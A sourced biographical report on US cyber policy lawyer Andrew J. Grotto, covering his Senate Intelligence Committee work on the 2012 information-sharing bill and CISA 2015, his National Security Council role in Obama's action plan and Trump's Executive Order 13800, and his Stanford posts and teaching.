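# Andrew J. Grotto: A Career in US Cyber Policy, from the Senate and the White House to Stanford

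## Education, nuclear policy and the Senate Intelligence Committee, to 2013

Andrew J. Grotto, who goes by AJ, is an American lawyer who has spent most of his career on US cyber policy. He first worked on nuclear weapons policy at a Washington think tank, then joined the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. He next worked at the Commerce Department and then at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments, where he served Presidents Obama and Trump. He has worked at Stanford University since 2017.

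| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2003 to about 2008 | Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: intern, later Senior National Security Analyst |
| About 2008 to 2013 | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence: professional staff member |
| 2013 to 2015 | Commerce Department: senior adviser on technology policy to Secretary Penny Pritzker |
| Late 2015 to May 2017 | National Security Council: senior director for cyber policy |
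| Since July 2017 | Stanford University |

Secure Ventures' podcast page *Ex Sr. Director for White House Cybersecurity Policy* (2023) dates his start at the think tank to 2003. The American Academy in Berlin, where he was a guest speaker in 2021, gives 2013 for his start at Commerce and July 2017 for Stanford. The start of his Senate job is the least certain date. When CISAC, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, announced his appointment in 2017, it credited him with nine years of work on cyber policy, beginning on Capitol Hill, which suggests he started there in about 2008.

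Institutions that hired or invited Grotto wrote most of these accounts, and such biographies tend to repeat what the subject supplies. His Senate years are easier to check because the Senate publishes its bills, speeches and some of its reports.

### From trade law to nuclear weapons

Grotto has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the University of Kentucky, a law degree from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in public administration from Harvard. His subject was international trade law, and he did not set out to work on security. In the Infosec podcast episode *National security cyber issues and Stanford's cyber policy program*, he said he left law school planning to spend a couple of years in Washington, perhaps on a congressional staff, and then look for a job as a law professor.

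While he looked for a paid job, he took an internship at the newly opened Center for American Progress. The center first wanted him for trade issues, but he ended up working for about five years on nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He worked on the Iranian and Korean nuclear programs and on what the United States should do with its own arsenal. Stanford University's *Andrew Grotto*, his staff biography, likewise describes his research and writing there on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and on their role in US strategy. Scott Sagan, a member of CISAC's core faculty, was an early mentor and introduced him to the Stanford center that later hired him.

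By 2008 he was getting bored. The stakes were high, he told Infosec, but he felt that the playbook for proliferation crises already existed and that he was maintaining a policy where he would rather have been making one. (In 2017 he put the same maturity to CISAC as an advantage. Non-proliferation had scholarship, precedent and practical experience for a policymaker to draw on, he said, and cyber policy had very little of any of them.)

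Grotto was wondering where else to go when he received an email that appeared to be from his boss, John Podesta, politely asking him to read a new report on Russian nuclear forces. The tone didn't sound like Podesta, so Grotto forwarded the message to the center's IT staff, who confirmed that it was phishing. He attributes it to Chinese military intelligence and says it was part of a wider campaign against Washington think tanks and both the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns, though he offered no technical evidence for this in the interview. He describes the email as the moment when he thought that "maybe the cyber thing is where I should go."

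In the 2017 announcement, Grotto gives a less colorful account of the same move, saying that the think tank was full of people who had served in government and that their enthusiasm for public service was infectious. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since this one explains why he left for government and the other explains why he chose the subject.

### On the Intelligence Committee's staff

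In *Additional Views* attached to a later committee report, Senator Rockefeller traced the Senate Intelligence Committee's origin to the findings of the Church Committee, the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in the 1970s. The agencies' work is almost entirely secret, so the Intelligence Committee's members must rely on their professional staff where other committees can use the press or outside experts. The staff hold security clearances, read the agencies' documents, question officials, and draft reports and bills.

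Grotto's biographies list several assignments on the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff but do not date each one. He was the lead staff member for Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the committee from 2009, on the intelligence agencies' cyber activities and on all the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. According to the American Academy in Berlin, he was also the committee's budget monitor for the NSA, tracking its funding requests and spending, and served on the bipartisan staff team overseeing covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the United States conceals its role. He was also a "designee", a staff member who advises a particular senator on the committee's business, first for Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and later for Kent Conrad of North Dakota.

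Both Stanford biographies also call him a "contributing author" of the committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program, a claim that the Senate's own documents can settle. The study was the largest project the committee had ever undertaken. A small group of staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records between early 2009 and late 2012, and the committee approved the study, which ran to over 6,700 pages, on 13 December 2012. It found that the CIA had misinformed the White House, the Justice Department and Congress about the program. The staff also checked 20 counterterrorism successes that the CIA had attributed to coercive interrogation and found that none of those claims was accurate.

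In her foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Feinstein credits Daniel Jones with leading the review and writing thousands of its pages, and Evan Gottesman, Chad Tanner and Alissa Starzak with years of research and drafting. She then names Grotto among fifteen staff members who "assisted in the review and provided valuable contributions." In her speech to the Senate on 9 December 2014, in the Congressional Record (2014), she lists the same fifteen as key contributors to the "drafting, editing, and review" of the report. The wording of the speech makes "contributing author" a fair description of Grotto, though the foreword alone would support only a weaker one.

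### The information-sharing title of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012

According to CISAC, Grotto led the negotiations over the information-sharing title of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and took the lead in writing it. CISAC says this title became the foundation of a law President Obama signed in 2015.

Title VII of S. 3414, in the version that the U.S. Congress (2012) printed that July, addressed a legal problem. A bank that spots an intrusion can help other banks by passing on technical signs of it, such as the address the attack came from. But the bill's premise was that privacy rules, antitrust law and the fear of lawsuits kept companies from monitoring for threats effectively. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed with that premise in its analysis, *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*.

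Section 701 lets any private entity monitor its own systems, and the traffic crossing them, despite the wiretap and surveillance statutes. The section lists what the company may look for, including malicious reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, attempts to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, and data an attacker has already taken. The company may also run countermeasures to protect its rights or property. It may do both on another party's network if the owner expressly agrees beforehand.

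The bill called the resulting technical signs "cybersecurity threat indicators", and a company could share them in two ways. Section 702 allowed it to give lawfully obtained indicators to any other private entity. Sections 703 and 704 allowed it to give them to a "cybersecurity exchange", a clearinghouse that would pass them on as close to real time as possible. The Secretary of Homeland Security would designate the exchanges after consulting the Attorney General, the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An exchange could be a civilian federal agency or a body outside the federal government, but the lead exchange had to be federal and civilian. Section 705 also allowed classified indicators to be shared with certified entities and people with the right clearance.

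Sharing was voluntary under Section 707, which barred federal agencies from requiring anyone to share and from withholding indicators from a company that provided none.

The privacy limits differed for companies and government. A company could use indicators it received from others only to protect systems against cyber threats. It had to make reasonable efforts to safeguard information that could identify specific people, remove that information if the indicator's supplier lawfully required it, and not use the data to gain an unfair advantage over the supplier. Federal agencies could pass indicators to law enforcement only if the information appeared to concern a cybersecurity crime, an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or a serious threat to minors. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to write privacy procedures, including prompt destruction of irrelevant data, and get the Attorney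 General's approval before issuing them. A person injured by an agency's intentional or willful violation of the rules could sue the United States for actual damages or $1,000, whichever was greater, plus legal costs.

In return, section 706 protected companies from lawsuits. It ordered courts to dismiss any civil or criminal case over authorized monitoring, or over indicators that a company gave to an exchange, to a critical infrastructure operator, or to its own customers if it sold security services. For sharing with any other private entity, immunity applied only if the company also sent the indicator to an exchange within a reasonable time. A firm that warned only a competitor had to rely on a defense of reasonable good faith. So the bill didn't require companies to report to an exchange, but it made not reporting legally riskier. The same section stopped agencies from using an indicator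 as evidence in a regulatory case against the company that had supplied it. Anyone who broke the rules knowingly or through gross negligence lost the protection.

*Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, a second Heritage Foundation analysis, called this far too weak. It argued that the bill protected only those who acted in good faith and without gross negligence, that a clever lawyer could always find a way to sue, and that nobody would share anything as a result. The bill gives companies more protection than that, because it requires good faith only for conduct outside the listed activities. The objection about gross negligence is harder to answer, because a plaintiff can allege it about almost anything.

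### How the bill failed

Title VII was one part of a long bill, and the larger dispute was over regulation. Heritage's first analysis had called the sharing provisions a solid improvement and urged Congress to pass them alone, leaving any new rules for later. By the autumn the bill relied on a voluntary program, in which owners of critical infrastructure who adopted certain security practices would get protection from punitive damages, faster clearances and priority help. But agencies could make the practices mandatory, according to a summary of S. 3414 hosted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, and those that declined had to explain why to Congress.

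Eight Republican senators, including John McCain and Richard Burr, offered a complete substitute called SECURE IT. Its text in the Congressional Record also opens with a title on information sharing, so the idea of sharing had support on both sides. The effort ended on 14 November 2012, when the Senate reconsidered a motion to close debate on S. 3414 and voted 51 to 47, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US SB2105*.

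### What came back in 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) addressed information sharing without the dispute over infrastructure standards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out its main provisions, and the law firms Mayer Brown (2025) and WilmerHale, in *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), describe its legal protections in more detail. Much of Title VII is recognizable in these provisions and protections.

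| Subject | Title VII of S. 3414 (2012) | CISA 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Own systems, and others' with consent | Own systems, and others' with consent |
| Lawsuits over monitoring and sharing | Immunity, with a condition on some company-to-company sharing | Immunity for activity that follows the Act |
| Lawsuits over countermeasures | Good-faith defense only | No immunity for operating "defensive measures" |
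| Legal privilege | Sharing does not waive it | Sharing does not waive it |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Use by regulators | Not as evidence against the company that shared | Limits on use in enforcement |
| Duty to share | None | None |
| Personal information | Reasonable efforts to safeguard it | Removal before sharing |
| Antitrust | No separate exemption | Express exemption |
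| Route to government | Designated exchanges | Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing program |

CISA 2015 differs from Title VII in several ways. Title VII granted immunity for some company-to-company sharing only if companies also told an exchange, and the Congressional Research Service lists no such condition in CISA 2015. Privacy was still a main concern in 2015, and the rule on personal information became stricter. CISA 2015 also made the antitrust exemption for companies explicit. An automated system replaced the exchanges, with a Homeland Security server sending indicators directly to participants' machines.

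### Two claims to the same law

Grotto and another former staffer, Jamil Jaffer, are both credited with originating legislation signed in 2015. The American Academy in Berlin calls Grotto the "principal architect" of the provisions signed into law that year. A biography of Jaffer on Podbean, a podcast site, states that he "wrote the original version" of the law as senior counsel to the House Intelligence Committee. The two claims can hardly both be right if read literally.

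Jaffer's claim most likely refers to H.R. 3523, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, although the biography does not give a bill number. Bills do not name the staff who draft them. The Senate received this one from the House on 7 May 2012 and referred it to the Intelligence Committee (U.S. Congress, 2012), where Grotto worked. Its stated purpose was to share "cyber threat intelligence" and "cyber threat information" between the intelligence community and "cybersecurity entities".

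The Senate line of bills began with Feinstein, who introduced S. 2102, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2012, according to the Congressional Record. The 2015 law has the same name apart from the year. The February text (U.S. Congress, 2012) already includes the exchanges and "cybersecurity threat indicators" found in Title VII of July's S. 3414, and some sentences are nearly identical. But where S. 2102 specifies "a Federal entity" as the lead exchange, S. 3414 specifies a civilian one. The July bill also provides that nothing in the title gives the Defense Department or the NSA new authority over anyone's cybersecurity. Somebody had negotiated this limit on the military's role, and Feinstein's lead staffer on the NSA is a plausible candidate.

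The 2015 law looks more like the Senate bills. It uses the term "cyber threat indicators" and has them shared through Homeland Security, and the Congressional Research Service traces its debates to a Senate Intelligence Committee report on the bill as first considered. This supports Stanford's statement that Grotto led the drafting of a 2012 title that later served as a foundation for the law, but not the description of him as "principal architect" of the 2015 provisions, because he had left the committee two years before they became law. Jaffer's claim is reasonable if "original version" means an early House bill on the same subject, and doubtful if it means the text that Congress enacted.

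### Renewal, ten weeks at a time

Congress wrote CISA 2015 to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. The law was revived on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. After a gap of a few days, a funding bill of 3 February extended it to 30 September 2026, as Inside Privacy reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026).

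Congress renewed the law before that last deadline, but only for about ten weeks. It now expires on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Members of both parties and the Trump administration support a longer extension, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is holding it up. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech in return for his consent. His complaint is largely about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the acronym CISA with the law, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the two. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh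 campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups had asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defense bill. The groups argued that defenders have less time to warn one another when AI systems find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. Only the House version of the defense bill contains the extension.

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much under the stopgaps, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. Daniel wants Congress to extend the law unchanged for a few years and use that time to add definitions for AI, including "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. According to Roll Call, any long-term deal might have to wait for the Congress that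 convenes in January 2027.

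## The Commerce Department and the National Security Council, 2013 to 2017

Grotto left the Senate committee in 2013 to become senior adviser on technology policy to Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker. According to CISAC, he advised her on privacy, the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet) and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He also followed both foreign developments that affected American technology companies and the government's national security reviews of proposed foreign investments in them. Those reviews combined trade law, his original subject, with the security work he had just left. None of his biographies describes a particular decision he influenced at Commerce.

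According to the American Academy in Berlin, he held both this post and his later White House one "on detail" from the Information Technology Laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce. This means he remained a NIST employee while working for another office. Stanford's biographies leave this out, but it may explain how he came to serve two presidents, since a civil servant on detail can stay after a president's political appointees have left, as they usually do when the president leaves office.

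### The senior director's job

Grotto was senior director for cyber policy at the National Security Council from late 2015 to May 2017, according to his Lawfare contributor page. The council has sometimes had two senior directors for cyber, one for defensive and domestic matters and one for offensive and international ones, according to a CyberScoop article on Michael Sulmeyer. Grotto's post appears to have been the defensive one. He told Infosec that he concentrated on defense and coordinated offensive policy only to some extent.

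His portfolio covered protecting critical infrastructure (banks, energy, communications, transport, health care and election systems), securing federal networks, consumer cybersecurity and incident response. CISAC also lists technology topics that overlapped with cyber policy, including encryption, surveillance and the national security side of AI and machine learning, but the biographies don't record anything specific he did on AI. Grotto told CISAC that he would struggle to name a directorate of the council that his team had not worked with on a "cyber and" problem, such as cyber and the financial sector or cyber and China.

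He compared the job to herding cats and explained it to Infosec with a hypothetical Russian hacking campaign against the electric grid. No department can handle that alone. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for critical infrastructure, and the Energy Department has expertise and regulatory authority over power companies. Law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the military may also have something to contribute. The senior director brings them together and works with them on a set of options, which go first to the deputy heads of the departments, then to cabinet members such as the Secretaries of State and Defense, and finally to the president.

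In his view the grid case is as much a Russia problem as a cyber problem. Somebody has to try to understand how Vladimir Putin thinks and where Russia is politically and economically vulnerable, and the best response may be an economic sanction. Technical knowledge still matters because the United States wants to respond proportionately, which requires knowing how serious the threat is.

Once the president has decided, the council's staff check that the departments follow through. Grotto didn't explain how, but the executive order discussed below shows one common method. It names the responsible officials, sets them deadlines and has them report back through a White House adviser. Following through may be the hardest part of the process. Gregory Touhill, the federal government's chief information security officer until January 2017, worked closely with the council's cyber staff. In CyberScoop's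 *Federal CISO to get second hat as National Security Council’s cyber director*, he said the main challenge had been getting departments and agencies "to execute well".

No press report of Grotto's appointment or departure has turned up, and neither has any public statement he made while in office.

### Obama's Cybersecurity National Action Plan

President Obama announced the Cybersecurity National Action Plan on 9 February 2016, the day he released his last budget proposal. CISAC credits Grotto with a "key role" in shaping the plan and driving its implementation. He had joined the council in late 2015, so he had at most a few months to shape the plan before the announcement and more than a year afterward to help carry it out. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, and fellow officials Scott and Felten explained the plan to the public in *The President's National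 Cybersecurity Plan* (2016).

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016) put the cost at more than $19 billion in the 2017 budget, over 35 percent more than Congress had provided for 2016. Much of the plan dealt with the government's own computers. Each agency had built and defended its own networks, often on old systems that were expensive to maintain and hard to secure. Obama proposed a $3.1 billion fund from which agencies could pay to replace these systems up front and recover the money over time. He also created Touhill's post, the first senior job devoted solely to cybersecurity across the federal government. Homeland Security was to increase its civilian cyber defense teams to 48. These teams try to break into agencies' systems to test their defenses, look for intruders already inside, and help after an attack. Another $62 million would go to recruiting and training, including scholarships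 for people willing to work for the government.

Several measures were for companies and the public:

- Homeland Security would double the number of its advisers who help companies assess and improve their security.
- A new national center would let companies test their systems under attack, for example on a replica of the electric grid.
- Homeland Security and the testing company UL would develop a certification program for connected devices, from refrigerators to medical infusion pumps.
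- Federal agencies would offer cybersecurity training to over 1.4 million small businesses and people connected with them.
- A national campaign would encourage people to protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a fingerprint or a texted code, as well as a password.

The plan also set up a Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, made up of people from outside government and supported by NIST. The commission was to recommend by the end of 2016 what the country should do over the next decade. The plan also promised, by spring 2016, a policy for coordinating the response to major cyber incidents, with a scale for rating their severity. Obama issued the coordination policy on 26 July as Presidential Policy Directive 41. Incident response was part of Grotto's portfolio, so he may well have worked on the directive, though neither Stanford nor the American Academy credits him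 with it.

Obama could create a post or a commission himself, but the modernization fund needed money from Congress. Rash (2017), in *Trump White House Withholds Cyber-Security Executive Order*, wrote that earlier administrations had not really tried a comprehensive upgrade because that money was hard to get.

### The leaked draft and the cancelled signing

A draft of Trump's first cybersecurity order, leaked to the Washington Post, came out on 27 January 2017, a week after the inauguration. It set deadlines of 60 and 100 days for reviews of the country's cyber vulnerabilities, adversaries and capabilities, and called for a report on incentives for companies to improve their security.

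Snyder and Sulmeyer (2017), in *Assessing the Draft Cyber Executive Order*, thought that the draft's opening sections could have come from an Obama strategy document. They were more worried that the White House appeared not to have coordinated the text with the departments. The draft did not mention the FBI, which had a leading role in investigating cyberattacks under Obama. Its review of capabilities covered only Homeland Security, the Defense Department and the NSA, leaving out the Energy Department, which Grotto's grid example would bring in at the start, and the Treasury, which has similar powers over banks. The draft also did not address international cooperation, and the council's process is supposed to catch gaps like these.

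Trump was due to sign an order on 31 January, after a meeting with security experts, but the White House cancelled the signing at the last minute without explanation. The Register's *Trump cybersecurity order morphs into 2,200-plus-word extravaganza* attributed the cancellation to the immigration order that had just caused chaos at airports. Trump had reportedly insisted that more departments comment on new orders first, and the departments then seem to have added to the text. However, a personal blog post, *Confusing the two Trump cybersecurity executive orders* (2017), says that the text officials described to reporters that morning was already a revised version, not the leaked one. If so, the rewriting had begun before the cancellation, and the wider consultation can explain only part of the change.

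### From the February draft to the signed order

The new text became public on 9 February, when Rosenzweig (2017), in *Revised Draft Trump EO on Cybersecurity*, published a copy he had received from three sources. It kept little of the leaked version, ran to over 2,200 words and called for at least ten reports, six of them addressed directly to the president. The Register called it "bloatware" and doubted that the reports would ever appear. Rash viewed it more favorably, as a wish list from many people but also the work of someone with real cybersecurity expertise.

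Three months later, on 3 May, Rosenzweig posted a further draft and mentioned a rumor that the order had been waiting for a separate one on government technology. The signed text fits that rumor. The February draft assigned a presidential assistant to coordinate the report on modernizing federal IT, but the final version gives the job to the director of the American Technology Council, which Trump had created at the end of April.

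Trump signed Executive Order 13800 on 11 May 2017, and his homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, presented it to the press about an hour later (Bossert (2017), in *Presser on Presidential Cybersecurity Executive Order*). With few exceptions it mirrors the February draft, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Issues New Cybersecurity EO* (2017), but some of the changes matter. The February draft aimed its section on botnets (networks of hijacked devices that attackers use together) at the owners of "core communications infrastructure", which would have singled out telecommunications companies. The final version covers the whole internet and is open to anyone outside the executive branch who chooses to take part. The final order also replaced a report on internet freedom with a strategy for international cooperation, one of the subjects Snyder and Sulmeyer had found missing in January,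 and added three reports on the cybersecurity workforce. It required at least 19 reports in total, according to Arnold & Porter's *President Trump's Executive Order on Cybersecurity* (2017), a law firm's guide for companies.

### What the order requires

The first part of the White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017) makes the heads of departments and agencies answerable to the president for cyber risk and requires each to start using NIST's cybersecurity framework immediately. NIST had written the framework to help critical infrastructure companies manage cyber risk, and their use of it was voluntary.

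Within 90 days each agency head had to report which risks the agency had reduced and which it had decided to accept, and why. The accepted risks included known flaws the agency had not fixed, such as software without the latest security patch. Accepting a risk can be reasonable because a fix may cost more than the harm it prevents, as Arnold & Porter point out, but agency heads could no longer do so without putting it in writing. Homeland Security and the White House budget office then had to judge whether these choices together adequately protected the government as a whole. The budget office had 60 days after receiving the reports to send the president that judgment and a plan to fix any shortfall, including urgent unmet budget needs.

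Before the signing, in The Register's *Trump's cybersecurity strategy kinda makes sense, so why delay?*, two security executives welcomed the idea of accountability. Richard Stiennon wanted to extend it down to every network administrator. Kirsten Bay warned that the people responsible would also need the resources to do the job.

The order also directs agencies to prefer shared services, such as common email and cloud systems, when they buy IT. Arnold & Porter warned that the push for newer software might lead agencies that depend on one supplier to pay it higher license fees. Grotto later raised a similar problem in his criticism of Microsoft.

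On critical infrastructure, the order mostly requires reviews. Homeland Security and other agencies had 180 days to identify the legal powers and technical abilities they could use to help the companies where an attack could be catastrophic, and they had to ask those companies what they needed. Reviews due in 90 days covered cyber risks to defense contractors and weapons systems, and whether federal policy did enough to make companies open about how they manage cyber risk. The Energy and Homeland Security departments also had 90 days to assess how long a cyberattack could cut off power and how ready the country was to cope. This assessment is close to Grotto's grid example, but it covers the damage and recovery and leaves out what to do about the attacker. Seven departments and agencies had to address that question in a joint report to the president on options for deterring adversaries.

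### What carried over from Obama

| Subject | Under Obama | Executive Order 13800 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary guide for critical infrastructure | Compulsory for federal agencies |
| Companies at greatest risk | Identified under a 2013 order | Same companies, with a review of how agencies can help them |
| Old federal IT | Proposed $3.1 billion fund | Report on modernization |
| Shared IT services | More of them on offer | Preferred when agencies buy |
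| Major cyber incidents | 2016 directive on coordination | Uses the directive's definition in the grid review |
| Workforce | $62 million proposed | Three reports |

The 2013 order in the table is Executive Order 13636, which also led to the NIST framework. Dark Reading wrote in 2018 that Trump's order mostly echoed and built on the policies of earlier administrations. The largest difference is that Obama's plan came with a budget request, while Trump's order provides no funds and makes its implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations".

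### Was Grotto the "principal architect"?

Both Stanford University's current biography and CISAC's 2017 announcement call Grotto the principal architect of the order. No independent source found for this report confirms this. The White House summary of the order names no drafter, and neither do the articles by Rash and The Register that compared the drafts. CISAC's announcement draws on an interview with Grotto and lists him as a press contact. The phrase also calls for caution because the American Academy uses it for his part in the 2015 information-sharing law, where it overstates his role.

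Still, the circumstances favor the claim. Drafting such an order was a normal task for someone in his post. According to DHS's *Andy Ozment*, an official biography, Ozment was responsible for developing Obama's Executive Order 13636 as the White House's senior director for cybersecurity. The timing fits too, since most of the final text existed by 9 February, when Grotto was in office, and the new White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, started only in March, according to Nextgov's *NIST Cyber Board Wants Trump Advisers to Show Up to Next Meeting* (2017). The order also builds heavily on Obama's policies, as one would expect from an official who had spent the previous year carrying them out.

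None of this points to Grotto specifically, because he led a team and other Obama-era staff had also stayed on. Several departments probably contributed to the text too. If he was the main drafter, he most likely drafted the version that appeared in February, since the January draft shows little sign of the coordination that was his job. CISAC published its claim before he arrived at Stanford in July 2017, when the people who had worked on the order could easily have disputed it. The claim is plausible but unproven.

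Grotto left the council the same month Trump signed the order. Heather King, another Obama-era official, was acting head of the council's "homeland" cyber portfolio, which closely matches Grotto's, until she left at the end of July. Grant Schneider then took over the portfolio while remaining acting federal chief information security officer, the job created by Obama's plan. Touhill told CyberScoop that these were "both full time jobs".

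## Stanford posts, teaching and private consulting since 2017

Grotto went to Stanford in the summer of 2017 on a two-year appointment. He held the William J. Perry International Security Fellowship at CISAC and a research fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center on the same campus. He was also a fellow of the Stanford Cyber Initiative. Amy Zegart, then CISAC's co-director, welcomed him as "one of the world's leading cyber policymakers".

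Grotto went to Stanford because cyber policy still lacked the scholarship and precedent he had known in the nuclear field. He told CISAC that the country couldn't wait decades for them to accumulate. The center appealed to him because it aimed to help build the cyber policy field.

### Four research questions

Grotto announced four subjects for his research:

- how to divide responsibility for cyber defense between the government and private companies, especially those that run infrastructure, and how to judge regulation and partnerships in that light
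- information operations, meaning attempts to influence people through hacked or online material, both as a threat to democracies and as something democracies might use
- what offensive cyber operations can achieve, and how far other countries' sovereignty should limit them
- the rules for global trade in information technology, including whether export controls, a traditional arms control tool, suit malicious cyber capabilities

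The first question is close to the one about mandatory security practices that divided the Senate in 2012. The last combines trade law and arms control, two subjects he knew before he worked on cyber policy.

He explained the third with an example. An adversary sits in Country X but has computers in Country Y and Country Z, so an operation against that adversary takes effect in countries that may have no part in the dispute. Suppose Y is an ally and the adversary rents space there on a commercial server. The United States could ask Y for permission, but that takes time and may tip off the target. If it acted without asking, Y might treat that as a violation of its sovereignty. Always requiring consent would put many targets out of reach, but without any rule the United States would find it hard to object when another country did the same to a server in Virginia. Grotto told CISAC that the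 choice would have "dramatic ramifications" for how the United States could use offensive operations, but he did not say which approach he preferred.

In July 2026 his Stanford University profile still listed these four interests in much the same words, but without the point about export controls. He hasn't abandoned the list, though it may be old, and his December 2025 book chapter on election hacking fits the second question.

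### The Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance

The program that Grotto directs began on 6 June 2019, according to a press release by New America (2019), a Washington think tank. It was one of four programs in Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center, part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). The other three worked on abuse of social media and other internet services, the effect of digital technology on democracy, and human rights online. Biographies often call Grotto the program's "founding director", and New America confirms this, having named him as director on the day of the launch.

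The launch event centered on a Stanford report with 45 recommendations for protecting American elections. The agenda, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Securing Our Cyber Future* (2019), lists Grotto on a panel about punishing foreign governments that interfere and about securing election systems, which had been part of his White House portfolio.

In an early description, *Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center expects AI, quantum computing and connected devices to change both warfare and the world economy. The program was to study how governments and businesses can manage risks that depend on one another, such as cybersecurity, privacy and safety. For instance, a software flaw in a connected infusion pump could expose a patient's records and also let an attacker change the dose. The program would also run short "boot camps" for congressional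 staff and journalists.

The best-known project of Grotto's program is DigiChina, which New America started in 2017 to translate and explain Chinese digital policy documents for English readers. New America wanted a university partner, so in 2019 it made DigiChina a joint effort with the program. Graham Webster, a cofounder, brought DigiChina to Stanford and is now its editor-in-chief, according to CISAC's *Graham Webster*. The translations cover China's cybersecurity law, its rules on data and AI, and its push to depend less on foreign technology.

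As of November 2026, CISAC also lists these activities:

- AI for Peace, which studies how the United States and its allies could spread the benefits of AI more evenly, what infrastructure countries at different income levels would need, and what the Global South wants from AI
- the Future of Decision-Making Project, on what happens to human judgment and accountability when officials rely on AI in defense and crises
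- an annual conference on technology and power in East Asia, with particular attention to semiconductor supply chains
- "Track II" exchanges, which are unofficial talks with experts from other countries

Webster is a research scholar in the program. Besides him and the two directors, the program relies on affiliates from across Stanford, visiting researchers and master's students, according to CISAC's *GTG About*.

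In 2021 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* placed the program in that center and named Grotto as the program's only leader. By March 2026 the program was at CISAC, another part of the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI), and CISAC's *GTG Home* named two leaders, Grotto and Colin Kahl. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 2021 to 2023 and became director of FSI on 1 January 2026. In announcing that appointment, FSI wrote that he had "most recently served" as the program's faculty director, which suggested that he was giving up the post. But FSI's *Colin H. Kahl* still listed him as faculty director in November 2026.

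The program's funding sources are less clear. In 2021 the Cyber Policy Center thanked more than a dozen supporters, including the Charles Koch Foundation, the Ford Foundation, the Defense Department and NIST, which was Grotto's formal employer during his years at Commerce and the White House. The center did not break down the funding by program.

### His current titles

Stanford's July 2026 profile gives Grotto's most reliable current titles, research scholar at CISAC and director of the program. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *MIP Faculty* also listed him as program director in November. Other biographies differ, including those published by the Hoover Institution, the privacy and security trade publication CPO Magazine, and the security company Fortinet (*AJ Grotto*).

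| Date | Source | Stanford title | Hoover title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | CISAC | Perry fellow | Research fellow |
| June 2019 | New America | FSI research scholar; program director | None given |
| 2023 | Fortinet | Perry fellow; founding director | Visiting fellow |
| May 2024 | Stanford University | Perry fellow; program director | Research fellow |
| January 2026 | Hoover Institution | Perry fellow | Visiting fellow |
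| June 2026 | CPO Magazine | Founder and co-director | Visiting fellow |
| July 2026 | Stanford University | Research scholar; program director | None given |
| November 2026 | Freeman Spogli Institute | Program director; head of the cyber specialization | None given |

Grotto's title is "co-director" because Kahl shares the leadership. His two-year Perry fellowship should have ended in mid-2019, and he was a research scholar by June 2019. But Stanford still called him a Perry fellow in May 2024, so he probably held the fellowship again or kept it alongside the other post. Hoover calls him a visiting fellow and is the best authority on its own title, though it may not have updated its page by 2026.

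### Teaching

Grotto teaches in the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy, a two-year FSI degree directed by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Students choose one of four specializations, and Grotto leads the one in cyber policy and security, which requires two set courses and at least three electives. He teaches its core course, Fundamentals of Cyber Policy and Security, and a course on economic statecraft, the use of economic tools such as sanctions in foreign policy.

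Grotto's core course lasts ten weeks because Stanford teaches in quarters rather than sixteen-week semesters. Stanford University's catalog entry, *Fundamentals of Cyber Policy and Security*, divides it into three parts. Students first learn the basics, then study how cyber problems connect with subjects such as economics, psychology, law and warfare. The last part is mostly case studies in which they take the role of a policymaker or senior executive. They write three short papers and a take-home exam, and must attend because the class depends on discussion. Any graduate student may enroll, but undergraduates need permission.

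With so little time, Grotto has to choose his material carefully. He told Infosec in 2023 that his consulting and the informal advice he still gives to parts of the government and Congress help him decide what to teach. He wants students to know what employers are looking for.

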